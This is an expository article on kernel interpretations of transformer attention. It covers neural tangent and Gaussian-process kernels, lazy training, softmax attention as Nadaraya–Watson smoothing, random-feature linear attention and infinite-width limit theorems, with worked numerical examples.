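# Kernel views of transformer attention: when attention behaves like a fixed kernel, and what that explains

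## What a kernel is, and what it means for attention to act like a fixed one

A transformer is a neural network for sequences, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Its characteristic part is the attention layer, which updates the representation of each item in a sequence using a weighted average over the items around it. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. Statisticians have used kernels for decades to fit curves and classify data, and they understand these methods much better than they understand neural networks. Given a kernel and some labelled examples, a single matrix formula gives the prediction for any new input. In 2018 theorists proved that some very wide neural networks, when trained in a particular way, behave like a kernel method whose kernel never changes. Researchers working on kernel views of attention study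 whether transformers can also behave this way, and how much the comparison explains about real transformers' behaviour.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words from a finite list called the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives exact pseudocode for the computation. We write x = x[1] x[2] … x[T] for a sequence of T tokens. One table holds a vector for each item of the vocabulary, and another holds a vector for each position. The embedding e_t of the token at position t is the sum of the token's vector and the vector for position t. Without the position vectors, the network would have no information about word order.

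An attention layer multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value:

q_t = W_Q e_t,  k_t = W_K e_t,  v_t = W_V e_t

To update position s, the layer takes the inner product of the query q_s with every key and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output o_s is the weighted average of the values:

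a_st = exp(q_s·k_t/√d) / Σ_u exp(q_s·k_u/√d),  o_s = Σ_t a_st v_t

For example, with two positions and scores of 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Models that predict the next token leave later positions out of the sum. In practice, a layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and a further matrix W_O combines their outputs. Most transformers alternate attention layers with small fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) and finish with a linear layer. Let θ be all the learned numbers, and let f(x; θ) be one output of the network on the whole sequence x, such as the score for a class.

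### Kernels, Gram matrices and one worked prediction

A function K(x, y) is a kernel if it is symmetric, meaning K(x, y) = K(y, x), and positive semidefinite, meaning the double sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at least zero for all inputs x₁, …, xₙ and real numbers c₁, …, cₙ. The easiest way to get one is to pick a list of numerical features φ(x) and set K(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). The double sum is then the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ), which cannot be negative.

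The Gram matrix is the n × n table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and K without arguments denotes it. Kernel ridge regression looks for a function of the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x). It chooses the coefficients α to minimise the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty λαᵀKα on the size of the function. The solution is

f(x) = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

where y lists the labels, I is the identity matrix and k(x) lists the similarities K(xᵢ, x) between the new input and each training input. (The vector k(x) has nothing to do with the keys k_t.) Other routes lead to the same formula. Gradient descent with a kernel and a matching penalty converges to it, as Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, recall before they apply it to transformers. It is also the mean Bayesian prediction for someone who believes that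 the labels come from a random Gaussian function with covariance K, plus noise of variance λ; Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give the derivation.

Take two training strings, AA with label +1 and AB with label −1, and let K count the positions at which two strings have the same letter. This is a kernel, because the features can be a row of ones and zeros that records which letter stands where. Each string agrees with itself at two positions, and the two strings agree with each other at one. With λ = 1,

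K + λI = [3 1; 1 3],  (K + λI)⁻¹ = ⅛ [3 −1; −1 3],  yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ = (0.5, −0.5)

The new string BB has no position in common with AA and one in common with AB, so k(BB) = (0, 1) and f(BB) = −0.5. If the labels mean "same letter twice" and "two different letters", this prediction has the wrong sign. A smaller penalty makes the error larger, and at λ = 0 the formula gives −1. For CC, which shares nothing with either training string, the prediction is 0. The formula uses a new input only through its similarities to the training inputs, so what a kernel method can do with new letters depends entirely on how the kernel treats a change of letters.

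### Two kernels from one network

A network can supply the kernel. Write its output as f(x) = w·z(x)/√m, where z(x) is the vector of m numbers in the last hidden layer and w holds the weights of the final layer. Draw the lower weights at random, freeze them, start w at zero and train w alone. What remains is a linear model on fixed random features, and its kernel is

K_rf(x, y) = z(x)·z(y)/m

Boix-Adserà and colleagues did this with a one-layer transformer that has no skip connections or layer normalisation. The attention output at a special token, which ends every string, passes through an MLP to the trained final layer. The network's kernel is random because it depends on the weights drawn. But it is also an average over many random units, so it converges to a deterministic value as the number of heads and all the internal dimensions go to infinity.

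That limit is also the covariance of a random function. If the entries of w are random and independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average of f(x)f(y) over w is again z(x)·z(y)/m. In a wide fully connected network, the output is a sum of very many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process, and its covariance here is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The kernel is built from the expected product of a hidden unit's outputs on two inputs, which Bahri and colleagues give in closed form for units that compute max(0, u). If the values entering the unit have variance one and correlation cos ω, the expected product is [sin ω + (π − ω) cos ω]/2π, which is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for inputs at a right angle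 and 0 for opposite ones. Attention needs a separate limit argument. With the usual 1/√d scaling, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, obtained a Gaussian process only by letting the number of heads grow.

Training only the last layer is not how anyone builds a language model. If every weight moves, the relevant kernel comes from gradients. Take one training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) with loss ½(f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², and write rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ for the error. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights to

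θ′ = θ − η rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

where ∇f lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. To first order, the output on any other input x then changes by

f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ)·(θ′ − θ) = −η rᵢ ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(xᵢ; θ)

The last factor is an inner product of features, so it is a kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it as the neural tangent kernel (NTK), usually written Θ(x, xᵢ). It measures how strongly a training step on xᵢ affects the output on x. If the output on xᵢ is 1 too low, η is 0.01 and Θ(x, xᵢ) is 20, the output on x rises by 0.2.

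The derivatives with respect to the final layer's weights contribute z(x)·z(y)/m to this sum, so the NTK is the random-feature kernel plus a term from the layers below. The starting weights need not be random: the same inner product can be computed at the weights of a pretrained model, where researchers call it the empirical NTK.

### The two approximations that make the kernel fixed

The one-step formula alone does not give a kernel method, because ∇f(x; θ) depends on θ and θ changes at every step. Two approximations close the gap. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, name them linearization and fixed features. Linearization drops the terms of order η² and higher from each step. It becomes exact as the steps shrink to zero, so it is seldom the weak point. The demanding one is fixed features: at every later step, the gradient ∇f(x;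 θ) must stay close to its value ∇f(x; θ₀) at the starting weights. If both hold, training the network amounts to training

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

which is linear in the weights, though still a complicated function of x.

It may seem odd that a network could learn anything while its gradients stand still. A tiny model from Bahri and colleagues makes it plausible. It has two vectors u and v of m weights each, a single training input 1 with target 0, and output f = u·v/√m. Its NTK is one number, Θ = (|u|² + |v|²)/m, and a gradient step gives

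f′ = f(1 − ηΘ + η²f²/m),  Θ′ = Θ − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηΘ)

If the output f starts at 1, the kernel Θ starts at 2, and the learning rate η is 0.1, one step lowers f to 0.80 at any large width m. It also lowers Θ by 0.38/m, which is 0.0038 for a hundred units and 0.000038 for ten thousand. Each weight changes only slightly, and these changes add up in the output but barely affect the gradients. Whether the kernel stays nearly fixed also depends on the learning rate. If η is between 2/Θ and 4/Θ, the output first grows until f² is comparable to m, and then Θ drops by an amount that does not vanish however wide the model is.

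Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that at finite width m, the kernel changes by at most a multiple of 1/√m if the learning rate is below a threshold. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 2¹⁷ steps, the change shrank faster with width, at a rate closer to 1/m, but neither the proofs nor this experiment involved attention.

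Width is not the underlying cause, though, because almost any smooth model has a nearly constant kernel if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). With such scaling, a very small change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, so training ends before the gradients change noticeably. They call this lazy training. In their experiments, image-recognition networks did worse when forced to train this way, and they judged it unlikely that lazy training explains the success of neural networks on hard tasks.

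Training is in the kernel regime, or lazy, when the network stays close to its linear approximation and the NTK barely changes. In feature learning, training changes the network's internal representations, and the kernel changes with them. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, report that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit, and that a kernel that shifts towards the target can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. These terms are not quite settled, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve even in the lazy regime. This argument has some merit, because the lower layers of an infinitely wide network do contribute to learning through many vanishingly small changes. But the mathematics depends on the kernel staying fixed, which it still does.

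### Three claims under one name

"Attention is a kernel method" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

| Claim | What the kernel compares | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights come from a kernel between tokens | One query and one key, through exp(q·k/√d) | In every softmax attention layer, random or trained, if one uses the word loosely: queries and keys come from different matrices, so the score need not be symmetric |
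| A random transformer defines a kernel between sequences | Two whole inputs, through last-layer features or gradients | At the starting weights; a deterministic formula requires a limit of infinite size |
| Training keeps the sequence kernel fixed | The same two inputs, before and after training | Only in the kernel regime |

The token-level claim describes a single pass through a single layer. It remains true even if the model's NTK has changed greatly, so it is not evidence about training. A sequence kernel that is well defined at the start may still change during training. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that for a simplified, linearized form of attention, the distance from the NTK grows with width, whereas it shrinks in the wide fully connected networks above. In the transformer of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, the sequence kernel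 stays fixed because only the last layer is trained. The drawback is that the attention weights are never trained.

### What theory gains from a fixed kernel

Once the kernel is constant, the whole course of training has an explicit solution. For squared loss, very small steps and a network whose output starts at zero, the derivation in the survey by Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gives the prediction after training time t as

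f_t(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))y

provided the Gram matrix is invertible. As t grows, the exponential dies away and leaves kernel ridge regression with λ = 0. One can write down what the trained network will output without training it. The direct calculation has its own cost, since inverting the Gram matrix takes time proportional to n³. Golikov and colleagues put it within reach for about ten thousand examples, and out of reach without major optimisations at a hundred thousand.

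A fixed kernel also makes it possible to prove that training converges. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent might get stuck, but squared error is convex in the network's outputs. With a fixed kernel, training descends this convex function directly, and Jacot and colleagues showed that it reaches the minimum if the kernel is positive definite on the data.

The formula also determines what a network learns first. The error splits into components along the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, and each component shrinks as e^(−μt), where μ is its eigenvalue. For the strings AA and AB, the Gram matrix [2 1; 1 2] has eigenvalue 3 for the eigenvector (1, 1), which gives both strings the same label, and eigenvalue 1 for (1, −1), which gives them opposite labels. The error in the average of the two predictions therefore decays three times as fast as the error in their difference,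 because the kernel scores the strings as similar. On large data sets, the same eigenvalues determine how many examples a task needs, so a theorist can predict a learning curve from the kernel and the task.

Recent work on transformers still makes this trade-off. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives matching upper and lower error bounds for transformers whose training is nearly lazy, meaning that the weights change only slightly and the kernel stays close to its initial value. The paper notes that error could fall faster if the kernel aligned with the target during training, but that a full analysis of that case would need an equation for how the kernel evolves and error bounds for a kernel that changes with time.

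## Softmax attention as a weighted average with a kernel over tokens

The claim that attention weights come from a kernel between tokens follows from rewriting the formula for one attention head.

### One head as a Nadaraya–Watson average

Suppose a statistician has measured a quantity y at points x₁, …, xₙ and wants to estimate it at a new point x. Nadaraya and Watson each proposed in 1964 to average the measurements, with weights from a similarity function:

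f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²), whose bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Unlike kernel ridge regression, this method doesn't fit coefficients or invert a matrix.

Write κ(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d) for the token-level kernel. The output of an attention head at position s is then

o_s = Σ_t κ(q_s, k_t)v_t / Σ_t κ(q_s, k_t)

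Softmax attention has the same formula as Nadaraya–Watson regression, with the query as the new point, the keys as the old points and the values as the measurements. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) worked out this reading in *Transformer Dissection*, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes Nadaraya–Watson regression as an early precursor of attention.

For a worked example, let d = 4, so that √d = 2, and take the query q = (2, 0, 0, 0) with three tokens:

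| Token | Key | Value | q·k/√d | κ(q, k) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |

The output is about 2.45. Token 3 gets most of the weight even though token 1 has a key identical to the query. To see why, split the kernel into three factors:

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(|q|²/2√d) · exp(|k|²/2√d) · exp(−|q − k|²/2√d)

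The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels in the average. The middle factor gives more weight to longer keys, and token 3 has the longest key. The last factor is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth d^(1/4). With this factor alone, the weights would be 0.703, 0.095 and 0.202, and the output would be 1.50.

If all keys have the same length, the middle factor cancels too, and attention is exactly Gaussian smoothing. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) equates the two for queries and keys of unit length, and finds that the bandwidth is the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores. Replacing the Gaussian with other classical kernels gives forms of attention in which many weights are exactly zero.

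### When the similarity is a kernel, and when it is fixed

The function exp(x·y/√d) is a kernel in the strict sense when x and y are vectors in the same space. Its Taylor series is a sum of powers (x·y)ⁿ with positive coefficients. Each power is a kernel because it is an inner product of features that are products of n coordinates, and a sum of kernels with positive coefficients is also a kernel. The series has infinitely many terms, so the list of features is infinite.

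Attention compares W_Q e with W_K e′, so swapping the two tokens changes their similarity. Let d = 2, let the embeddings be A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), let W_Q leave vectors unchanged, and let W_K send B to (1, 0) and A to zero. The similarity is exp(1/√2) ≈ 2.03 when A is the query and B is the key, but 1 when the roles are reversed. This asymmetry is useful in language because interpreting a pronoun may require information from its noun even when the noun can be interpreted without the pronoun.

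In *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, Wright and Gonzalez (2021) develop a theory of the asymmetric case in which the similarity is an inner product of two different infinite feature lists, one for queries and one for keys. They also prove that q·k can approximate any continuous function of the two tokens if the queries and keys are computed by large enough two-layer networks. The kernel can therefore be nearly any positive function of two tokens, so describing attention this way places very little restriction on what it does.

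Setting W_Q = W_K restores symmetry. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) treats this condition as necessary and notes that it makes the transformer less expressive, but it is enough for the product W_QᵀW_K to be symmetric and positive semidefinite. In experiments by Tsai and colleagues, using equal matrices barely changed performance. The BLEU score (higher is better) went from 33.98 to 33.78 on German–English translation, and the perplexity (lower is better) went from 24.10 to 24.01 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. They also built a strictly valid kernel by multiplying a symmetric kernel for word content by another for position. It scored 34.71 and 24.28 on the two tasks, compared with 33.62 and 24.10 for a leading asymmetric design with 50% more attention matrices. These models were small by present standards. Even with a symmetric kernel, the attention weights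 remain asymmetric because each query has its own normalising sum, which may partly explain why performance changed so little.

After training, the weights no longer change, so κ is a fixed function of the vectors that enter the layer, and the model uses it for every prompt. Above the first layer, those vectors already depend on context, so the same two words can have different similarities in different sentences. During training, however, every step changes W_Q and W_K, which changes κ. In Nadaraya–Watson regression, a statistician picks the kernel in advance and at most tunes its bandwidth. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) draws the same contrast between attention, which learns its similarity from the responses, and the classical method, which uses only the distance between inputs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*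 (2026) describes the transformer as a smoother whose kernel the optimiser tunes to the task.

### Random features and linear cost

The kernel form has been most useful in practice for reducing the computation that attention requires. A sequence of T tokens has T² pairs of positions, and each pair needs an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, so the computation grows as T²d. If κ(q, k) were an inner product of short feature vectors, one could compute attention without going through the pairs.

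The exact features are infinite in number, but random ones can stand in for them. For a vector z of independent standard normal numbers and any fixed vector u, the average of exp(z·u) is exp(|u|²/2). Put u = (q + k)/d^(1/4). Then |u|²/2 = (|q|² + |k|²)/2√d + q·k/√d, and moving the first term to the other side gives

exp(q·k/√d) = E_z[φ(q; z)φ(k; z)],  φ(x; z) = exp(z·x/d^(1/4) − |x|²/2√d)

Now draw M vectors z₁, …, z_M and let Φ(x) be the list of the M numbers φ(x; z_m)/√M. The inner product Φ(q)·Φ(k) is an average over the draws, so it approximates κ(q, k). Substituting it into the attention formula gives

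o_s ≈ [Σ_t v_t Φ(k_t)ᵀ]Φ(q_s) / [Σ_t Φ(k_t)]·Φ(q_s)

The query is now outside both sums, so the model can compute them once and reuse them for every query. If it reads left to right, it can update them as each token arrives. This takes on the order of TMd operations, fewer than before by a factor of T/M, which is about 1,600 for T = 100,000 tokens and M = 64 features. To represent the past tokens, the model stores only an M × d table and a list of M numbers, however long the text is.

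In *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues introduced this reordering and pointed out that the running sums make the model a recurrent network. They reported performance similar to ordinary transformers' and up to 4,000 times faster generation of very long sequences. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) then supplied the positive features derived above. Earlier random features for the Gaussian kernel used sines and cosines, which can be negative and so can produce negative similarities. These can bring the normalising sum close to zero and make training unstable.

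With positive features, the pairs with the largest similarities are the hardest to estimate, because the relative variance of the estimate from M independent draws is [exp(|q + k|²/√d) − 1]/M. In the three-token example, a relative error of 10% takes about 5,400 draws for token 2 and about 200 million for token 3, which carries most of the weight. Later work has therefore concentrated on better draws. The Performer paper makes the vectors z exactly orthogonal. *FAVOR#* (Likhosherstov, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds parameters to the features and solves for the values that minimise the variance, which in practice lowered it by a factor of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) or more.

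Recent methods learn the features. *LUNA* (2025) computes them with small trained networks and is not designed to reproduce exp(q·k/√d). It had the best average accuracy among efficient transformers using equal compute on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences, so a useful token-level kernel does not have to resemble the exponential one.

Badiei Khuzani, Honnaiah and colleagues (2026) come closer to a truly fixed kernel in *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers*. They fit the features to the labels during the first fifth of training and then freeze them. Each token's vector serves as both query and key, so the similarity is symmetric. In a two-layer network, the best variant for classifying sentence sentiment reached 81.9% accuracy, against 80.5% for softmax attention with trained query and key matrices. On recognising duplicate questions, the same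 variant reached 78.4% and another reached 79.1%, against 80.1% for softmax attention. Gaps of this size mean little with three random seeds, but freezing the token-level kernel did not severely reduce accuracy on these small tasks.

### How many features a pretrained layer needs

The variance formula gives a pessimistic estimate because it treats each pair of vectors in isolation. The queries and keys in a trained layer may lie close to a few directions, in which case fewer features suffice. Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) used this idea to derive a bound and a procedure in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*.

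Their measure comes from kernel ridge regression. With Gram matrix K and penalty λ, that method turns the training labels y into the fitted values K(K + λI)⁻¹y. The trace of the matrix in front of y is the number of degrees of freedom:

N(λ) = tr K(K + λI)⁻¹ = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ)

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of K. An eigenvalue far above λ counts as almost one and an eigenvalue far below it as almost zero. The strings AA and AB from the earlier example have eigenvalues 3 and 1, so at λ = 1 they amount to 1.25 degrees of freedom instead of 2. For attention, the inputs are the queries and keys of one layer, treated as draws from a single distribution, and an operator over that distribution takes the place of the matrix.

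The theorem allows the vectors z to come from a distribution adapted to the layer, with weights that correct for the change. Under the best such distribution, it is enough to take

M ≥ (4N(λ)/t²) log(64N(λ)/δt²)

features. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the mean squared error of the approximate kernel over pairs of tokens is at most C₁λt/δ + C₂t², where C₁ and C₂ depend only on the kernel and the layer's inputs. (The main text of the paper prints t instead of t² in the condition on M, but the proof in its appendix needs t².) So the number of features should grow in proportion to the degrees of freedom, up to a logarithm. A second part of the theorem bounds the error in the sum Σ_t κ(q, k_t)v_t. This is the numerator of the attention formula, and the bound does not carry over directly to the ratio if the denominator is small.

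Nishikawa and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through two pretrained models, GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, and computed each head's degrees of freedom from a sample of its queries and keys. These varied widely between heads. In the first layer of GPT-2, eleven of the twelve heads had between 2 and 16, and the twelfth had 150. Because the heads in a layer share one feature dimension, they based each layer's dimension on the head with the most degrees of freedom, then scaled the dimensions to fit a fixed average across layers. With an average of 64 features, the second layer of GPT-2 had 182 and the ninth had 28. With an average of 128, the first layer of Pythia-1B had 277 and the last had 9. Most of the complicated token comparisons therefore seem to happen in the early and middle layers, and in only a few heads of each.

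The best distribution for z is too hard to compute, so they trained the features instead, which puts the resulting models outside the strict scope of the theorem. They tried three ways of training: end to end on next-token prediction, layer by layer to match the original attention weights, and layer by layer to match the values of the kernel itself. The accuracies below are averages over seven question-answering and reasoning tasks, after fine-tuning:

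| GPT-2 version | Accuracy | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original softmax attention | 0.427 | 3.36 |
| Equal dimensions, end to end | 0.414 | 3.97 |
| Equal dimensions, matching attention weights | 0.396 | 5.41 |
| Equal dimensions, matching kernel values | 0.398 | 6.25 |
| Degrees of freedom, end to end | 0.418 | 5.27 |
| Degrees of freedom, matching attention weights | 0.419 | 4.02 |
| Degrees of freedom, matching kernel values | 0.397 | 6.68 |
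| Performer | 0.395 | 8.16 |

Guessing would score about 0.36 on these tasks, so the accuracies can't separate the methods well, though they suggest that little is lost. The next-token loss is more informative: the best model with feature dimensions chosen by degrees of freedom has a perplexity of about 56, against 29 for the original. Choosing dimensions this way clearly lowers the loss when each layer is trained to match the original attention weights. Equal dimensions give a lower loss with the other two training methods, including matching the kernel's values, which is the closest of the three to what the theorem bounds. The results therefore support dividing up the features by degrees of freedom for only one of the three training methods.

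### Kernel regression on the examples in a prompt

Attention can also perform regression, the task for which Nadaraya and Watson designed their formula. During in-context learning, a model solves a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose the prompt contains n points with their labels, x₁, f(x₁), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), followed by a new point whose label the model must predict. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proved that one softmax attention block, given a suitable nonlinear embedding of the data, can compute a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson average. In *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025), Shen, Hsu and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer that starts from the raw prompt and outputs exactly this average of the labels.

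The network works on a table with one column per example, one for the new point and n blank columns. The first layer copies the new point into every blank column, and the second subtracts a different example from each copy. The third computes the squared length of each difference and divides it by −h². The fourth copies the matching labels into the same columns. In the last layer, the new point attends to these n columns, using the third layer's results as scores. Softmax turns the scores into the Gaussian weights, which are then applied to the labels. The same network parameters work for every bounded function f and every set of points in a given range. The construction is inefficient, using up to nD heads in a layer, where D is the number of coordinates of each point. Its first four layers use max(0, u) instead of softmax.

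The construction leads to an error bound. Assume that the points lie on a smooth surface of dimension p inside the D-dimensional space, and that |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most a constant times the distance along the surface to the power α, with 0 < α ≤ 1. Train on Γ different functions, each with a prompt of n examples. The expected squared error on a new function is then at most

C₁nD³√(log(nDΓ)/Γ) + C₂n^(−2α/(2α+p)) (log n)^(1+3p/2)

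The second term is the error of kernel regression, and its exponent comes from balancing two contributions to the squared error. Examples within distance h of the new point have labels that differ from the right one by up to about h^α, which contributes h^(2α). There are about nh^p such examples, and averaging only that many contributes about 1/(nh^p). The two contributions balance at h = n^(−1/(2α+p)). If α = 1 and logarithms are ignored, halving the squared error takes four times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. The exponent does not depend on D.

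Shen and colleagues describe this rate as optimal up to logarithms, but the classical lower bound they rely on is for noisy labels, and the labels here are exact. In this setting, copying the label of the nearest example already gives a smaller squared error, of order n^(−2α/p).

The first term comes from learning the procedure from training tasks, and it can be large. For α = 1 and p = 2, it becomes as small as the second term only when the number of training tasks, Γ, reaches about n³D⁶. With 32 examples in three dimensions, that is about 24 million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

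The bound applies to the network with the lowest possible training error in its class, which may not be the one gradient descent finds. Nor does it imply that the best network performs kernel regression, since the proof uses only the fact that its training error is no higher than that of the constructed network. To find out what training produces, Shen and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 random smooth functions on a sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 for prompts of four examples, 0.75 for eight, 0.69 for sixteen and 0.67 for thirty-two. In the three shorter settings, between 5% and 8% of test prompts gave a negative correlation. So the trained networks weight nearby examples more heavily, but any similarity that decreases with distance would correlate with a Gaussian, and the match weakens as prompts get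 longer. In a further check, GPT-2's attention scores from real sentences formed a kernel-like curve when plotted in descending order. This adds little evidence, because any set of scores sorted this way would give a decreasing curve.

The labels in these prompts are inputs to a network whose weights stay fixed, unlike the training labels in kernel ridge regression. The Nadaraya–Watson formula gives the output of a head once W_Q, W_K and W_V are known, but it does not determine which matrices training will produce from a given set of labelled strings, how many strings the network will need, or what the trained network will output on a string with new tokens. Answering those questions requires a kernel between whole sequences.

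## Limit theorems for attention layers with random weights

The sequence kernel of a random transformer has a deterministic formula only in a limit of infinite size. Infinite width is enough for fully connected networks, but not for an attention layer with the usual scaling, because some of the layer's randomness is in a small table of attention scores that doesn't grow with the network.

### Why the usual argument fails

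Let z(x) be the vector of outputs from the m units in one layer of a fully connected network on input x. The next layer computes Wz(x), where the entries of W are independent Gaussians with variance 1/m. For a given z, the coordinates of Wz are independent Gaussians, each with covariance z(x)·z(y)/m between inputs x and y. This is the same average over units as in the random-feature kernel. If it converges to a constant as m grows, the next layer's average also converges because the coordinates are independent, and the argument repeats layer by layer. *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) extended this argument to many architectures, including convolutional and recurrent networks, by writing each network as a program made of a few basic operations. Attention fits into this framework only after a change of scaling.

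In a transformer, let z_t(x) be the vector at position t, and let C_tv(x, y) be the limit of z_t(x)·z_v(y)/m, which compares position t of sequence x with position v of sequence y. One attention head computes the scores

g_st = q_s·k_t/√d

If W_Q and W_K are independent Gaussian matrices, g_st is a sum of d products with mean zero, divided by √d. By the central limit theorem, it becomes Gaussian as d grows, and its variance, C_ss C_tt, does not shrink. A sequence of T tokens has T² scores per head at any width, so widening the network does not provide more scores to average over. All output channels (the coordinates of the output vectors) also use the same scores. Hron and colleagues point out that neither of the standard methods of proof works under these conditions.

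Let A be the T × T matrix of attention weights, which is fixed once the scores are given. Each channel of the values is Gaussian across positions with covariance C, so for given scores each channel of the output is Gaussian with covariance ACAᵀ. A new draw of the network's weights changes A and therefore this covariance, so over all draws the output is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Two channels of the same head are uncorrelated but not independent, because they share A, and when one has a large variance, so does the other.

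The effect is easiest to calculate for a sequence of one token with C = 1. Softmax would always give this token a weight of 1, so suppose instead that the layer uses the score itself as the weight. A single head then outputs gv, the product of two independent standard normal variables. With H heads, scaled to keep the variance at one, the output is

y = (g₁v₁ + … + g_H v_H)/√H

Given the scores, y is Gaussian with variance S = (g₁² + … + g_H²)/H. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so

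E[y²] = E[S] = 1,  E[y⁴] = 3E[S²] = 3(1 + 2/H)

Excess kurtosis is E[y⁴]/E[y²]² − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavy tails. Here it equals 6/H, which is 6 for one head and 0.06 for a hundred. The correlation between the squares of two channels is 1/(H + 3), which falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 over the same range. Adding channels does not remove the randomness in the average of their squares, because that average approaches S, which is itself random.

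Hron and colleagues simulated attention layers with d = 1,000. The output of a single-head layer clearly differed from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, while the output of a hundred-head layer did not.

With softmax, the effect can be much smaller than in the one-token example. For two uncorrelated tokens of unit variance, the weights are a and 1 − a, and the output variance a² + (1 − a)² always lies between 0.5 and 1. Integrating over the random scores gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.12/H, which shrinks with the number of heads at the same rate as in the one-token example.

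### Dividing the scores by d

Yang removed the randomness by replacing √d with d. The score q_s·k_t/d is an average of d products, so it converges to its mean. The attention weights become constants, so the output covariance is no longer random and the layer-by-layer argument works even with one head.

The drawback is that the mean is zero when W_Q and W_K are independent. Every score then tends to zero and every attention weight to 1/T, whatever the tokens are. Write K_su(x, y) for the covariance of the layer's output between position s of x and position u of y. In this limit,

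K_su(x, y) = (1/T²) Σ_t Σ_v C_tv(x, y)

The right side does not depend on s or u, so all positions receive the same output. Hron and colleagues note that this is the kernel of global average pooling, which replaces a sequence with the mean of its vectors.

Starting with W_Q = W_K avoids this. Each token's query then equals its key, and the score between positions s and t converges to C_st(x, x), their similarity in the layer's input. Positions attend most to positions like themselves. If ā_st(x) is the softmax of these similarities over t, the kernel is

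K_su(x, y) = Σ_t Σ_v ā_st(x) ā_uv(y) C_tv(x, y)

For two uncorrelated tokens of unit variance, each token's score is 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the attention weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. These weights now depend on the input but not on the random draw of the parameters, so all heads attend in the same way at the start of training, and adding more heads does not change the limit.

Hron and colleagues proved that this kernel also cannot reproduce the convolutional kernel for every input covariance, whatever fixed attention weights are chosen. For example, a convolution with a two-pixel filter compares two image patches by matching left pixel with left and right with right, so its kernel gives each of these pairs a weight of ½ and left–right pairs a weight of zero. Fixed attention weights cannot do this because the weight on a pair is a product ā_st ā_uv. If left–left and right–right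 both have positive weight, so do left–right and right–left.

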